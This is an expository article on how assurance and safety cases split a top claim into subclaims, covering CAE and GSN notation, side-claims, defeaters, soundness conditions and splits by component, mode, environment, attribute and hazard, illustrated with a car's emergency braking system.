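# Decomposition in assurance arguments: sound, incomplete and non-compositional splits

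## Assurance arguments and the decomposition step

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, requires the argument to show that the system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". A case for a braking system in city traffic therefore does not cover the same system on a motorway.

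Many industries have worked, and still work, without such arguments. Manufacturers follow a rulebook and document that they did so. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) discusses DO-178C, the guideline for airliner software, which lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs but does not explicitly explain why meeting them is enough. When Rushby wrote, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. But this excellent record comes from past designs, and a new kind of system may fail in ways that the committee behind the rulebook never encountered. An assurance case has to include the explanation that DO-178C omits, of why meeting the objectives is enough.

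Safety cases drew much more attention after a fire killed 165 people aboard the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) recounts that the public inquiry called for safety assessments to take the form of a safety case, updated at regular intervals and after every major change. Safety cases have since spread to medical devices, road vehicles and autonomous products.

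The company that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, and independent assessors and certification authorities decide whether to accept it. ISO (2022), in its standard 15026-2 on the structure of assurance cases, notes that a case written for developers may differ from one written for regulators, even for the same system. All readers judge for themselves whether the evidence suffices. The company has a stake in the answer, which makes it a poor judge of its own work. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, consider confirmation bias a valid worry about any purely positive argument, and vigorous, sceptical debate the best defence against it.

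### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, an introduction by Adelard, the London consultancy that developed the approach, gives examples as different as "Unit testing is complete" and "Design personnel are suitably qualified". Evidence is the material on which the claims ultimately rest, such as a hardware reliability report. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

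Evidence seldom connects directly to the top claim of an assurance argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model arguments for autonomous systems with machine-learning parts, observe that a top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute. The argument's writer therefore breaks it into smaller claims, and keeps breaking those down until a test report or an analysis can address each claim at the bottom. The parent claim in one step is a subclaim in the step above. The resulting diagram looks like a tree, although one report may support several branches.

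### One step taken apart

For example, a manufacturer might want to claim that a car's automatic emergency braking system is acceptably safe in city traffic. A camera films the road ahead, and a pedestrian detector marks the people in each image. A decision unit calculates whether the car is about to hit one of these people and, if so, sends a braking command, which the brakes carry out. The detector is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification.

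Safety here means controlling hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. Examples include failing to brake for a pedestrian in the car's path, and braking hard when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind.

The obvious first move is to split the claim by component, with one subclaim for each of the four parts:

1. The camera delivers images of the required quality in city traffic.
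2. The detector marks pedestrians in those images as accurately as its requirements demand.
3. The decision unit orders braking, in time, when a marked pedestrian is in the car's path.
4. The brakes deliver the deceleration that the decision unit orders.

Besides these four statements and the parent claim, a complete step needs a side-claim and a written justification. The side-claim states the condition under which the step is valid. Here it might be that the four components make up the whole system, and that the system is acceptably safe in city traffic whenever all four perform as the subclaims state. The justification gives, in ordinary prose, the reasons for believing the step. The manufacturer might write that every braking manoeuvre runs from camera to detector to decision unit to brakes, and that no other part of the design can start or block one.

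Logically, the side-claim is another premise, and an author could list it as a fifth subclaim without weakening the step. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) acknowledge this in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* and call the distinction between side-claims and subclaims methodological. They keep side-claims separate because these conditions are often the main source of residual doubt, and a reviewer should be able to find them. In practice, authors often leave them out. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues omitted many from their published templates for brevity, but warned that a real case would have to state and justify them.

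The justification has a different status from the claims around it. Engineers can measure how hard the brakes slow the car, but they have to use their judgment about the system to decide whether the four subclaims suffice for the parent claim. In the software described in Bloomfield and colleagues' 2024 report, the parent claim counts as true when all its subclaims and its side-claim count as true, and otherwise as unsupported. The justification has no effect on that calculation, and the program treats it as good until somebody records an objection. A diagram in which every claim counts as true may therefore still contain a step whose reasoning nobody has examined.

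### The same step in two notations

Engineers commonly draw these arguments in one of two notations: Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. Most elements of the two notations correspond, although the arrows point up from the support in CAE and down from the parent claim in GSN.

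| Part of the step | In the braking example | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent claim | The braking system is acceptably safe in city traffic | Claim (oval) | Goal (rectangle) |
| Kind of step | Argument by component | Argument (rounded rectangle) | Strategy (parallelogram), optional |
| Subclaims | One each for camera, detector, decision unit and brakes | Claims (ovals) | Goals (rectangles) |
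| Side-claim | The four parts are the whole system, and their performance suffices | Claim (oval) beside the argument | Assumption (oval marked A) |
| Justification | Every braking manoeuvre runs through the four parts | Text in or attached to the argument | Justification (oval marked J), optional |
| Evidence, lower down | Brake test report | Evidence (rectangle) | Solution (circle) |

CAE and GSN correspond least closely at the side-claim. In CAE, a side-claim is an ordinary claim that the author can support with further argument. Its GSN counterpart, the assumption, is by definition a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsubstantiated, and the core notation permits no supporting link to it. SCSC gives the example "All credible hazards have been identified", attached to an argument that the developers have eliminated all hazards. To argue for that statement, the author must restate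 it as a goal.

GSN also allows an author to draw the parent goal directly above its subgoals with no strategy between them. Under SCSC's rules, the diagram means the same thing with or without the strategy, namely that the truth of the subgoals is sufficient to establish the parent. Rushby accepts such omissions as abbreviations but warns that different readers may fill the gap with different reasons and never find out that they disagree. In a control-system example from an earlier edition of the GSN standard, the goal "acceptably safe to operate" sits directly above two subgoals, which state that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards and that they have built the software with a rigour suited to those hazards. The reader has to work out why the two together amount to safety. McGeorge and Glomsrud are stricter than Rushby and hold that the validity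 of the conclusion remains undefined without a stated justification.

A CAE diagram can also omit the argument between claims. Adelard, which developed CAE, calls the argument element optional and permits a direct link where the intended audience already understands the approach, although Rushby describes CAE as a method that does not tolerate this omission. The choice of notation is partly a matter of convenience. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a sample argument that an AI model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, uses CAE because its diagrams are easier for newcomers to read.

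### Decomposition among the building blocks

Decomposition is one of a small set of standard steps in CAE, called building blocks. Substitution transfers a claim from one object to an equivalent one, such as from a simulation model to the real car. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "acceptably safe" with a limit on the collision rate. Calculation derives the parent claim from the values in its subclaims, or proves it mathematically. Evidence incorporation links a claim to the report or measurement that directly supports it. The exact defeater block, added after the original five, supports a claim by refuting its negation.

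Evidence incorporation and substitution are often used together, and Bloomfield and Rushby have an example that would fit the software in the decision unit. Engineers test a program, and the evidence incorporation step records only that the tests reached a specified coverage of the code. The substitution step infers a more useful claim from this, that the program contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging routines that a fault could activate. Even this modest inference needs a side-claim, for example that the engineers measured coverage on the executable code and not on the source text.

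Substitution, concretion and the exact defeater block each have a single subclaim. Decomposition has two or more, which creates a problem of its own: some part of what the parent claim covers may belong to none of the pieces. (Calculation can have several subclaims too, but there a formula or a proof fixes how they combine.)

In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived the blocks from an empirical analysis of the structure of real cases. The side-claim comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's earlier work on everyday argument, and for a time engineers used the more Toulmin-like name "side-warrant". Bloomfield and Rushby later made the blocks part of a stricter method, Assurance 2.0. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), they ask that the subclaims and the side-claim together entail the parent claim, so that it cannot be false while all of them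 are true. An author must flag any step that falls short of this. Adelard's *ASCE*, a program for drawing assurance cases, has had node types for the blocks since version 5.1, from 2022.

The international standard is less demanding than Assurance 2.0. ISO does define an assurance case as containing a "convincing and sound argument", and a sound argument as one with true premises and a conclusion that must be true if they are. An inference derives a claim from a list of other claims under a specified context. But the rules for inferences, which JSA's *JIS X 0134-2* reproduces in a Japanese draft with the same technical content, let the author either justify this step or rely on an "obvious inference" where readers can be expected to agree without a justification. A GSN diagram with no strategy node counts as using an obvious inference. ISO places no requirements on the quality of a case's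 contents, so an author can follow the prescribed structure exactly and still split a claim badly.

### Putting a doubt on record

People therefore have to find bad splits themselves, and Assurance 2.0 lets them record what they find as defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step of the argument. A defeater can begin as a vague feeling that something is missing, which an assessor marks on the diagram as a red oval and makes more precise later. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it.

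Somebody must then investigate the defeater. If it is valid, the authors must repair the argument, and perhaps the system, unless they can show that the remaining risk is insignificant and openly accept it as a residual doubt. If it is mistaken, they can keep it in the file with its refutation for later readers with the same worry.

An assessor of the braking system might attach a defeater to the side-claim, objecting that the four subclaims omit hard braking for a pedestrian who is not there. The manufacturer could reply that the second subclaim already covers this, because the detector's accuracy requirements limit false alarms as well as misses. That reply may be good, depending on how the engineers worded the requirements and whether limiting false alarms per image also limits dangerous braking in the street. Until someone settles this, the side-claim counts as unsupported, and so does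 the claim that the braking system is acceptably safe.

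## When the subclaims entail the parent claim

Whether the manufacturer's reply about false alarms is good enough depends on what a decomposition step has to achieve. For a parent claim C and subclaims C₁ to Cₙ, the step is sound if

> side-claim and C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ imply C.

The side-claim and subclaims have to imply the parent claim in the strict sense of entailing it, so that the parent is true in every possible situation where they are all true. In the weakest sense of "imply" that logicians use, every statement implies every true statement, so "the car is red" implies "the car is safe" if the car happens to be safe. An assessor who does not yet know whether the car is safe cannot use that kind of implication to find out.

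Subclaims can entail a parent claim without the parent entailing them. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) sets a stricter rule for a method in which a language model splits up claims about an AI agent's work. The subclaims must be individually necessary as well as jointly sufficient, which makes the parent equivalent to all of them together. For example, the claim that a coding agent has fixed a bug splits into "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced", and it is false if either subclaim is false. An assurance argument does not need subclaims that are individually necessary. The braking system might still be acceptably safe with brakes slightly weaker than the fourth subclaim requires, because the engineers allowed a margin. In such an argument, a false subclaim leaves the parent claim unsupported but does not show that it is false.

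### Splits over a list

Many argument steps split a claim by hazard, component or operating mode. Rushby's example is an aircraft part that is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The part's overall safety follows only if there are no other modes.

The condition at work here has a short proof, which Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, set out. Suppose the parent claim is that every item in a set S has some property P, for example that every hazard is under control. The author sorts the items into groups X₁ to Xₙ and writes one subclaim for each group, saying that everything in it has P. The subclaims entail the parent if

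> S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ,

which means that every item of S lies in at least one group. To see why, pick any item of S. By the condition, it lies in some group, and the subclaim for that group says that everything in it has P. So the item has P, and since it could have been any item, all of S has P. The groups may overlap without harm. But if some item lies in no group, the proof breaks down, and that item may be the very one that lacks P.

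This establishes only a statement about every item. Often, though, the parent claim is about the whole that the items make up, and then the author must also show that the property distributes, meaning that if every component has P, the system has P. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) therefore ask for evidence, when a step enumerates items, that the list is complete and that the claim distributes over it.

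Some properties hold for a whole program if they hold for each of its components. One example is never raising a runtime exception, which is an error, such as a division by zero, that occurs while the program is running. An exception always arises in the code of some component, so if no component can raise one, neither can the program. The subclaims must cover all the code, including third-party libraries, and each must hold for every input that its component can receive in the assembled program.

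Engineers can prove that some properties hold for a system if they hold for its components, but the safety of an aircraft does not follow from the safety of its parts, even when the list of parts is complete. An argument that an aircraft is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are safe leaves out the engines, but adding them and every other missing part would not make the argument valid. It is hard to say what a safe wheel is, apart from one that carries its load without breaking. Engineers could also assemble a full set of parts that all meet their specifications and end up with an aircraft too tail-heavy to control.

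Timing is an intermediate case. Suppose a controller has to respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. "Responds within 10 milliseconds" does not distribute, since three parts that each took 9 milliseconds could take 27 together. But durations add up, and 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, which is within the limit by one millisecond. This argument assumes that the parts run one after another, that each runs once, and that joining them takes no more than the spare millisecond. Two handovers of 0.6 milliseconds each could bring the total to 10.2, and the controller would then miss its deadline although all three subclaims were true.

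Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a longer deadline of the same kind, taken from Barrett and colleagues' *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). The parent claim is that a dangerous AI function goes out of service within one week. The subclaims are that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five days of the detection, and the system goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false. These limits add up to exactly seven days, so there is no slack. The step also needs a side-claim that the update settles at once whether the top claim is still true. If the developer finished the update on the sixth day and then spent two days debating what it meant, the system could stay in service past the deadline.

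### Unsound steps and false subclaims

An argument can fail because a step is unsound or because a subclaim is false, and the two faults need different repairs. If tests show that the car's brakes deliver less deceleration than the decision unit orders, the fourth subclaim is false. The step is still sound, and the engineers need better brakes. If all four subclaims are true but a parking computer that nobody listed can also send braking commands, the step is unsound. Further tests of the camera, the detector, the decision unit and the brakes would not reveal this, because all four would pass.

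Murphy and colleagues separate inference from evidence in their definitions. They count an assurance case as supported only if every step is a sound inference and every piece of evidence is adequate for the claim it supports, and they prove that the top claim of a supported case follows. The proof concerns the inferences, and they assume that somebody can decide whether the evidence is adequate.

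*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies "valid" and "sound" to whole arguments. An argument is valid if its parts connect properly under a single top claim and every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption. A program can check this from the shape of the diagram, so a valid argument can still be nonsense. An argument is sound if it is valid and its steps and evidence are also good.

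A valid step also cannot make up for weak support lower in the argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, someone draws a card and shows that it is an ace. This makes it more likely that the card is the ace of hearts, which would entail that it is red. But the evidence gives no reason to think the card is red, since it could just as well be the ace of clubs. The evidence supports only the "ace" part of "ace of hearts", so Bloomfield and Rushby ask for strong support for every part of a compound claim.

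### Why the subclaims are joined by "and"

Authors sometimes offer two independent lines of support for the same claim. For instance, they might use both testing and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, to show that a program contains no unreachable code. In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, testing removes some of the concerns about the parent claim and static analysis removes others, so the parent follows only if both subclaims hold. They reject an "either-or" reading, in which a reader who dislikes the tests can rely on the analysis.

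They are cautious because "C₁ or C₂" entails C only if each subclaim entails C on its own. This requirement is much stronger than the one for "and", and an author with two imperfect methods usually cannot meet it. An author who can meet it includes both subclaims to protect against a mistake in one of them.

An either-or step is valid when either subclaim alone is enough to establish the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby find such steps useful in refutations. Suppose an assessor objects that the car will brake hard on a clear road while a lorry is close behind. Because this scenario needs both things to happen together, the manufacturer can refute it by showing either that the car never brakes hard on a clear road or that it never does so with a lorry close behind.

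### Steps that only suggest their conclusion

Many real steps do not meet the condition for entailment. In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby observe that steps in current practice are often inductive rather than deductive, meaning that the subclaims strongly support the parent claim without ensuring it. A manufacturer might list twelve hazards, show that the system controls each one, and conclude that the system is safe because experienced engineers searched hard and found no others. The search is a decent reason to accept the conclusion, but the engineers could have missed a thirteenth hazard.

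Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They argue that if the subclaims merely suggest the parent, either the reasoning is fallacious or some subclaim is missing. Rushby, in *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases*, adds that such arguments have gaps "of unknown size". This seems the strongest argument for deductive steps. The thirteenth hazard could be a squealing brake or a fatal crash, and the manufacturer's argument doesn't help a reader tell which.

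However, engineers have long used claims that strengthen a step without closing the gap between its subclaims and the parent claim. Rushby finds some in DO-178C's guidance on reviewing a program's high-level requirements, where the aim is to show that these correctly represent the system requirements. Two objectives seem to cover that: everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the software requirements, and the software requirements contain nothing extraneous. But the guideline has five more objectives, including that the requirements are verifiable, and verifiable requirements can still be wrong. Rushby suggests reading some of the five as confidence claims, which make it more believable that the reviewers did the two main checks properly.

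Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon turned this idea into a method in 2011. The person writing the assurance case makes a main argument about the system's safety and marks selected links in the GSN diagram as assurance claim points. Each point refers to a separate argument for trusting that link. For the link between a list of hazards and the safety claim, that argument might describe who compiled the list and how. This keeps the main argument short, and readers can look up the separate arguments where they have doubts. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, use assurance claim points as their example of a confidence argument.

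Assurance claim points and side-claims require much the same evidence, so the dispute is about what happens when that evidence is missing. In Assurance 2.0 the side-claim is a premise, and without it the parent claim has no support. With an assurance claim point, the main argument still looks complete when the confidence argument is weak, and readers have to judge for themselves how much that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter approach does not seem to have spread far. Barrett and colleagues note that in a study of 19 practitioners, no more than two identified Assurance 2.0 as a method for gaining confidence.

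Philosophers call the strict position natural language deductivism, a name that began as a term of abuse. Rushby credits the name to the philosopher Trudy Govier, who argued that informal arguments do not work this way. Rushby replies that assurance cases need a suitable standard of their own, whatever holds for informal arguments in general. Under this standard, the premises need only be reasonable or plausible, not certain, and the conclusion is then reasonable or plausible too.

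Engineers cannot be expected to have a complete argument for a system they are still designing. For this stage, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side-claim along the lines of "something missing here", which makes the step formally deductive but has no evidence beneath it. The engineers can carry on designing, and the unsupported claim stays on the diagram as a reminder.

### Does a side-claim only move the doubt?

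One objection to that placeholder is that anyone can make any step deductive by adding the side-claim "if the subclaims are true, so is the parent", without learning anything about the system. The side-claim in the braking example comes close to this. An engineer can investigate its first half, that the four components make up the whole system, but its second half, that the system is acceptably safe whenever all four perform as stated, is just the assumption that the step works.

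Rushby anticipates the objection and replies, "No, it is not a trick". Rushby's slides use the completeness of a list of hazards as an example. Engineers who carry out a hazard analysis can cite their method, how diligently they applied it, how well it has worked in the past and which standards they followed. This turns a possible gap in the reasoning into a claim supported by evidence, which people can weigh as they would any other evidence.

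This reply works when the side-claim is about something that people can check. In Bloomfield and Rushby's testing example, the parent claim is that the test process is sound. The subclaims are that the test procedure is sound, that the testers tested the actual software, and that the test oracle (the means of judging whether a result is correct) is sound. The side-claim is that nothing else threatens the soundness of the testing. Specialists can investigate that separately, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that they develop a general theory of sound testing, which other projects could reuse. Specialists would have nothing to investigate if the side-claim merely restated the step.

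Even so, the reply establishes less than Rushby's slides suggest when they contrast arguments that have gaps with arguments that have none. If the hazard analysis missed a hazard, the side-claim is false, and the deductive argument is as wrong as the inductive one would have been. The manufacturer has not necessarily reduced the total doubt, but has shown reviewers which claim to challenge.

### Checking the steps

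People do most of this checking by reading, so it helps to know what bad reasoning looks like. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists fallacies with examples about small drones. One is that a drone is safe because it has a collision avoidance system, which may be necessary for safety but is not sufficient. Another is that a drone is safe because of 100 successful flights, but past success does not guarantee future safety. In both examples, the reason could be true and the conclusion false.

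One of the examples, "The battery won't fail if the battery works correctly," fails for a different reason. The inference is valid, since every claim entails itself, but it is useless because it restates what the author was supposed to show. In a good split, the subclaims must therefore entail the parent claim and also be easier to support with evidence than the parent.

Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, can verify a step once somebody has written its claims in formal logic. Murphy and colleagues give an example about the order of events. They write "a precedes b" to mean that b never happens unless a has happened first. Then "a precedes c" and "c precedes b" entail "a precedes b" without any side-claim or engineering judgment, because if b has happened, c happened earlier, and a earlier still. In the braking system, a could be the camera taking an image, c the detector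 marking a pedestrian, and b the decision unit ordering the car to brake.

Writing out a proof for every argument takes a lot of work. *PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) instead proves general templates in the proof assistant Lean, including the split over a list. Most such templates are sound only under a precondition, for example that the groups cover the whole set, so anyone who uses a template must show that its precondition holds.

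The researchers tried this on a family of infusion pumps, which give patients drugs or other fluids. Optional features produce 36 valid versions of the pump. The top claim is that after an alarm the pump gives no dose until somebody turns the alarm off. A search of the design model finds every alarm state, and the argument has one subclaim for each. Because the subclaims are derived from the model, they are certain to cover every alarm in it. If the real pump had an alarm that the model lacked, the argument would not cover it. The researchers wrote this partial case themselves to show that the method is feasible, and they say the method still needs testing on real projects.

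Lean checks only the formal text, not the English around it, so it could not catch a slip in the printed text of *PLACIDUS*. The paper gives the covering condition backwards, as X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ ⊆ S, which holds even if no groups are listed. The template cannot be proved sound from that condition, so the version in Lean must be different. The 2025 article prints the condition correctly.

Most assurance arguments are written entirely in ordinary language. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) partly formalize them. They record each claim as an object, a property and an environment, so "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" becomes three entries in a form. (ArduCopter is an open-source drone.) Language models can fill in the form, though the researchers call this support limited. A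 plug-in for *ASCE* then turns each step into a rule that the parent claim holds if its subclaims and side-claim hold. A logic program uses these rules to try to derive the top claim from the evidence.

This procedure does not check whether the inferences are sound, so if an engineer has drawn a bad one, the program will apply it as a rule. The program can find gaps only through further rules that people have to write. For ArduCopter, Murugesan and colleagues wrote one that requires three properties for the top claim: the software meets its intent, is correct, and is innocuous, meaning roughly that it does no unacceptable harm. If the case does not include a claim that the software is innocuous, the program reports the omission. Another rule requires every assessment to be complete, and it revealed a security assessment that the case did not show to be finished. These checks are useful, especially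 since the program can repeat them whenever the case changes. But they would not detect that a fourth property was missing if the engineers had not thought of it.

A formal claim may also not mean what the engineers think it means. In the braking example, "the camera takes an image before the car brakes" is true, in Murphy and colleagues' sense of "precedes", if the camera took a single image at the start of the journey. The engineers presumably wanted a recent image of the pedestrian. The same problem can arise in Murphy and colleagues' model-checking step, in which a program explores every possible run of a design. The parent claim is that the system always reaches a safe state after an alarm, and one of the subclaims is that the formula given to the program expresses this correctly. Under the formula, a safe state must "eventually" follow, so a pump that took a week to reach one would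 satisfy it. The program can confirm that the design satisfies the formula, but the subclaim about the formula's meaning rests on expert opinion.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), which concerns proof checking while AI systems are running, similarly warns that checking a step does not supply a legitimate specification or establish that the step's assumptions about the environment hold. Murphy and colleagues also allow engineers to leave a claim informal, though this gives less assurance that the argument is sound.

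It is debatable how much formality improves an assurance argument. Graydon, who co-proposed assurance claim points, has questioned whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, partly because fewer people can read a formal argument. Murugesan and colleagues cite the steep learning curve and limited expressiveness of fully formal notations as reasons for formalizing arguments only partly. The case for formality is probably strongest where the claims are already close to mathematics, such as claims about the order of events in a program. For a claim like "acceptably safe in city traffic", someone would first have to decide what counts as acceptable, which a proof assistant cannot help with.

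## Ways to split a claim and the condition each one needs

Once the manufacturer has decided what "acceptably safe in city traffic" means, it still has to choose what to divide, and it could start with the system, the property or the setting. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) allows any of these, since it describes decomposition as a way to "partition some aspect of the claim". In Rushby's paraphrase, Adelard's catalogue lists eight kinds of split: by component, architecture, property, environment, function, mode, configuration and phase. Rushby adds a ninth, by hazard. The choice of split affects what the side-claim has to establish.

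### Components and architecture

In the simplest split by component, the author shows that every part has the property claimed for the system, for example that no component of a program ever raises a runtime exception. More often, each part needs its own subclaim, as in the braking example. It is then hard to show that the parts together give the system the property, because each subclaim describes a single part and not how the design connects the parts.

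Suppose the decision unit's program shares a processor with a program that plays music. When engineers test the decision program alone, it orders braking in time. In the car, the music program gets stuck in a loop and occupies the processor for half a second, or it overwrites the memory that holds the pedestrian's position. Either fault makes the subclaim about the decision unit false on the road, although it was true on the test bench.

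A split by architecture adds subclaims about the design that joins the parts. Rushby's example is a partitioning architecture. On a shared processor, this typically means that each program has its own memory and time slots, which no other program can touch. One subclaim is that the partitions hold. The subclaims about the programs can then assume what Rushby calls "a relatively benign environment", so the result from the test bench also holds in the car. The engineers can therefore argue about the decision program separately, and they don't need to show that the music program works well, only that it stays within its partition.

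Partitioning stops one program from interfering with another, but it does not stop bad information from travelling along a permitted link. The detector can still send the decision unit a wrong position on time. The programs may also share things that the partitions do not divide, such as a power supply. The author therefore has to state which kinds of influence the architecture rules out, and show that the subclaims about the parts deal with the rest. Engineers often write a contract that states what each part may assume about the others.

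### Functions, modes and configurations

A split by function divides what the system does. Emergency braking might consist of warning the driver, slowing the car and holding it still afterwards. Each function may need several components, and one component may serve several functions, so the functions do not correspond one to one with the parts. The side-claim is that the list of functions is complete and that the functions do not interfere with each other. Authors tend to neglect the second condition. For example, the holding function could keep the brakes on while the driver tries to accelerate away from an approaching lorry, even though the brakes and the accelerator are both working as specified.

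A mode is a way the system itself behaves, such as takeoff, climb or cruise for an aircraft system. The author claims that the system is safe in each mode, with a side-claim that there are no other modes and that the changes between modes are safe. Rushby uses the division into ground, air and transition as an example of modes in one place and of environments in another. The mode and the environment usually match, but the software might be in its ground mode while the aircraft is in the air. Strictly read, a subclaim about ground mode covers that situation, so if the engineers tested ground mode only on the ground, their evidence supports only a narrower claim.

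Configurations are versions of the system, like the 36 variants of the infusion pump in the previous section. The author needs a subclaim for each configuration and a side-claim that people will use only those configurations. This split tends to fail after the assurance case is finished, for example when a car's owner attaches a trailer, which lengthens the stopping distance, or when a software update produces a version the case never covered.

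### Operating environments

A claim can be split by dividing the system's surroundings into kinds and claiming that the system is safe in each. This is difficult because surroundings vary in several ways at once. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a stop-sign detector on a self-driving car. It lists six features that could affect the detector: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is obscured, and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, such as "none", "low", "medium" and "high" for fog.

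Writing one subclaim per level would give 21 subclaims. But the levels combine in 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 ways, and a detector that works in fog and in darkness may not work when it is both foggy and dark. Some combinations never occur, and Paterson and colleagues require training and test data only for the viable ones. They also add test images with combinations known to be especially hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

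An author can make sure a split covers all of a system's possible surroundings by dividing them into one kind and everything else. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) do this at the top of the model argument in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. One subclaim is that the system is sufficiently safe inside the operating context its developers defined, and the other is that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. The system is always either inside or outside that context, so the split cannot miss a case as long as the boundary is clear.

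The drawback is that the second subclaim covers everything the developers did not plan for. Under that subclaim, Hawkins and colleagues ask for evidence that the system recognizes the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and follows a strategy for minimizing risk while outside it. The first is easy to forget, but if the braking system is meant only for city traffic, it must detect that it is on a motorway before it can behave differently there.

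### Attributes

An attribute split, which Adelard calls a split by property, divides the property and leaves the system whole. The usual example is security, which authors divide into confidentiality (nobody reads the data without permission), integrity (nobody alters the data without permission) and availability (people with permission can access the data when they need it). Carleton University's *A Security Property Decomposition Argument Pattern for Structured Assurance Case Models* presents a reusable pattern for this split, based on a study of existing security cases.

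Splitting "the system is secure" into confidentiality, integrity and availability is sound by definition if "secure" means only those three properties. But *From What to How* (Sayar, Messe and colleagues, 2025) lists six properties that secure systems should preserve, adding authenticity, authorization and accountability. Under that definition, the three subclaims do not entail security. For example, a bank's records could be confidential, intact and available even if nobody could establish which clerk had approved a payment. More evidence for the three subclaims would not resolve a disagreement about what "secure" means. The side-claim has to include the definition used in the parent claim and the reason it suits the system.

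Some lists of attributes give signs of a property rather than define it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, discuss an example by Michael Holloway of NASA, in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument has four subclaims: Tim has met all the legal requirements, has not been in an accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive less safely than usual. They ask whether these are the most important topics and whether they are enough. They would have specialists answer this in a separate theory of driving safety among young men, with statistics and risk factors, which the argument could cite. That seems right, since the four attributes are only signs of safe driving, and all four could be true of a driver who has simply been lucky.

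Meeting one attribute can also damage another. A website that locks an account after three wrong passwords protects the customer's confidentiality, but it also lets anyone who knows the customer's user name lock the customer out. The split is still sound, because the parent claim follows if all the subclaims are true. But separate evidence for each subclaim may not show that they can all be true together. For example, making a pedestrian detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. If engineers measure misses at one setting and false alarms at another, each subclaim can have a good test report even if no setting makes both true.

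The side-claim should therefore be that one version of the system, with one set of settings, has all the attributes. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues consider only models that meet the limits on both missed signs and false detections, then choose the one with the best trade-off between the two.

### Hazards

Rushby calls the split by hazard "a surprising absence from Adelard's list", because it is one of the most common ways to structure an assurance argument. Rushby suggests that Adelard may regard it as a kind of environment split, since Adelard mentions dividing an argument by threats from the environment. This would cover only some hazards, because others start inside the system, as when a detector error makes the car brake for a pedestrian who is not there.

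The hazard split is popular because it takes little work to justify and apply. If safety means controlling hazards, then "the system is safe" and "the system controls every hazard" mean nearly the same thing, so the author hardly has to argue that the property distributes. Engineers have usually done a hazard analysis already, so the list exists, often with an estimate of each hazard's severity. The form also transfers easily to other subjects. For instance, *Safety case template for frontier AI* splits a claim over ways an AI model could contribute to cyberattacks.

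The side-claim requires a complete list of hazards, and Bloomfield and Rushby also want the author to justify that the argument considers them "both individually and in combination". Rushby shows how easily people overlook the combinations. In the control-system example from the GSN standard, the developers have eliminated the first of three hazards and kept the probabilities of the second and third below one in a million and one in a thousand per year, respectively. Rushby writes this out as a deductive step, then points out that it isn't deductive because it treats the hazards as independent and ignores their combinations. If the second and third hazards do more damage together than either does alone, the developers did not account for that damage when they chose the limits.

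Bloomfield and Rushby explain that two hazards therefore need three subclaims, one for each hazard alone and one for both together. They add that a hazard might arise a second time while the system is still dealing with the first, as when another pedestrian steps out in front of a car that is already braking. With n hazards there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, counting each hazard alone, so twelve hazards would need 4,095 subclaims, which is too many to write. An author can instead argue that most of the hazards cannot affect each other, or add a subclaim for "everything else", which completes the list but may be very hard to support.

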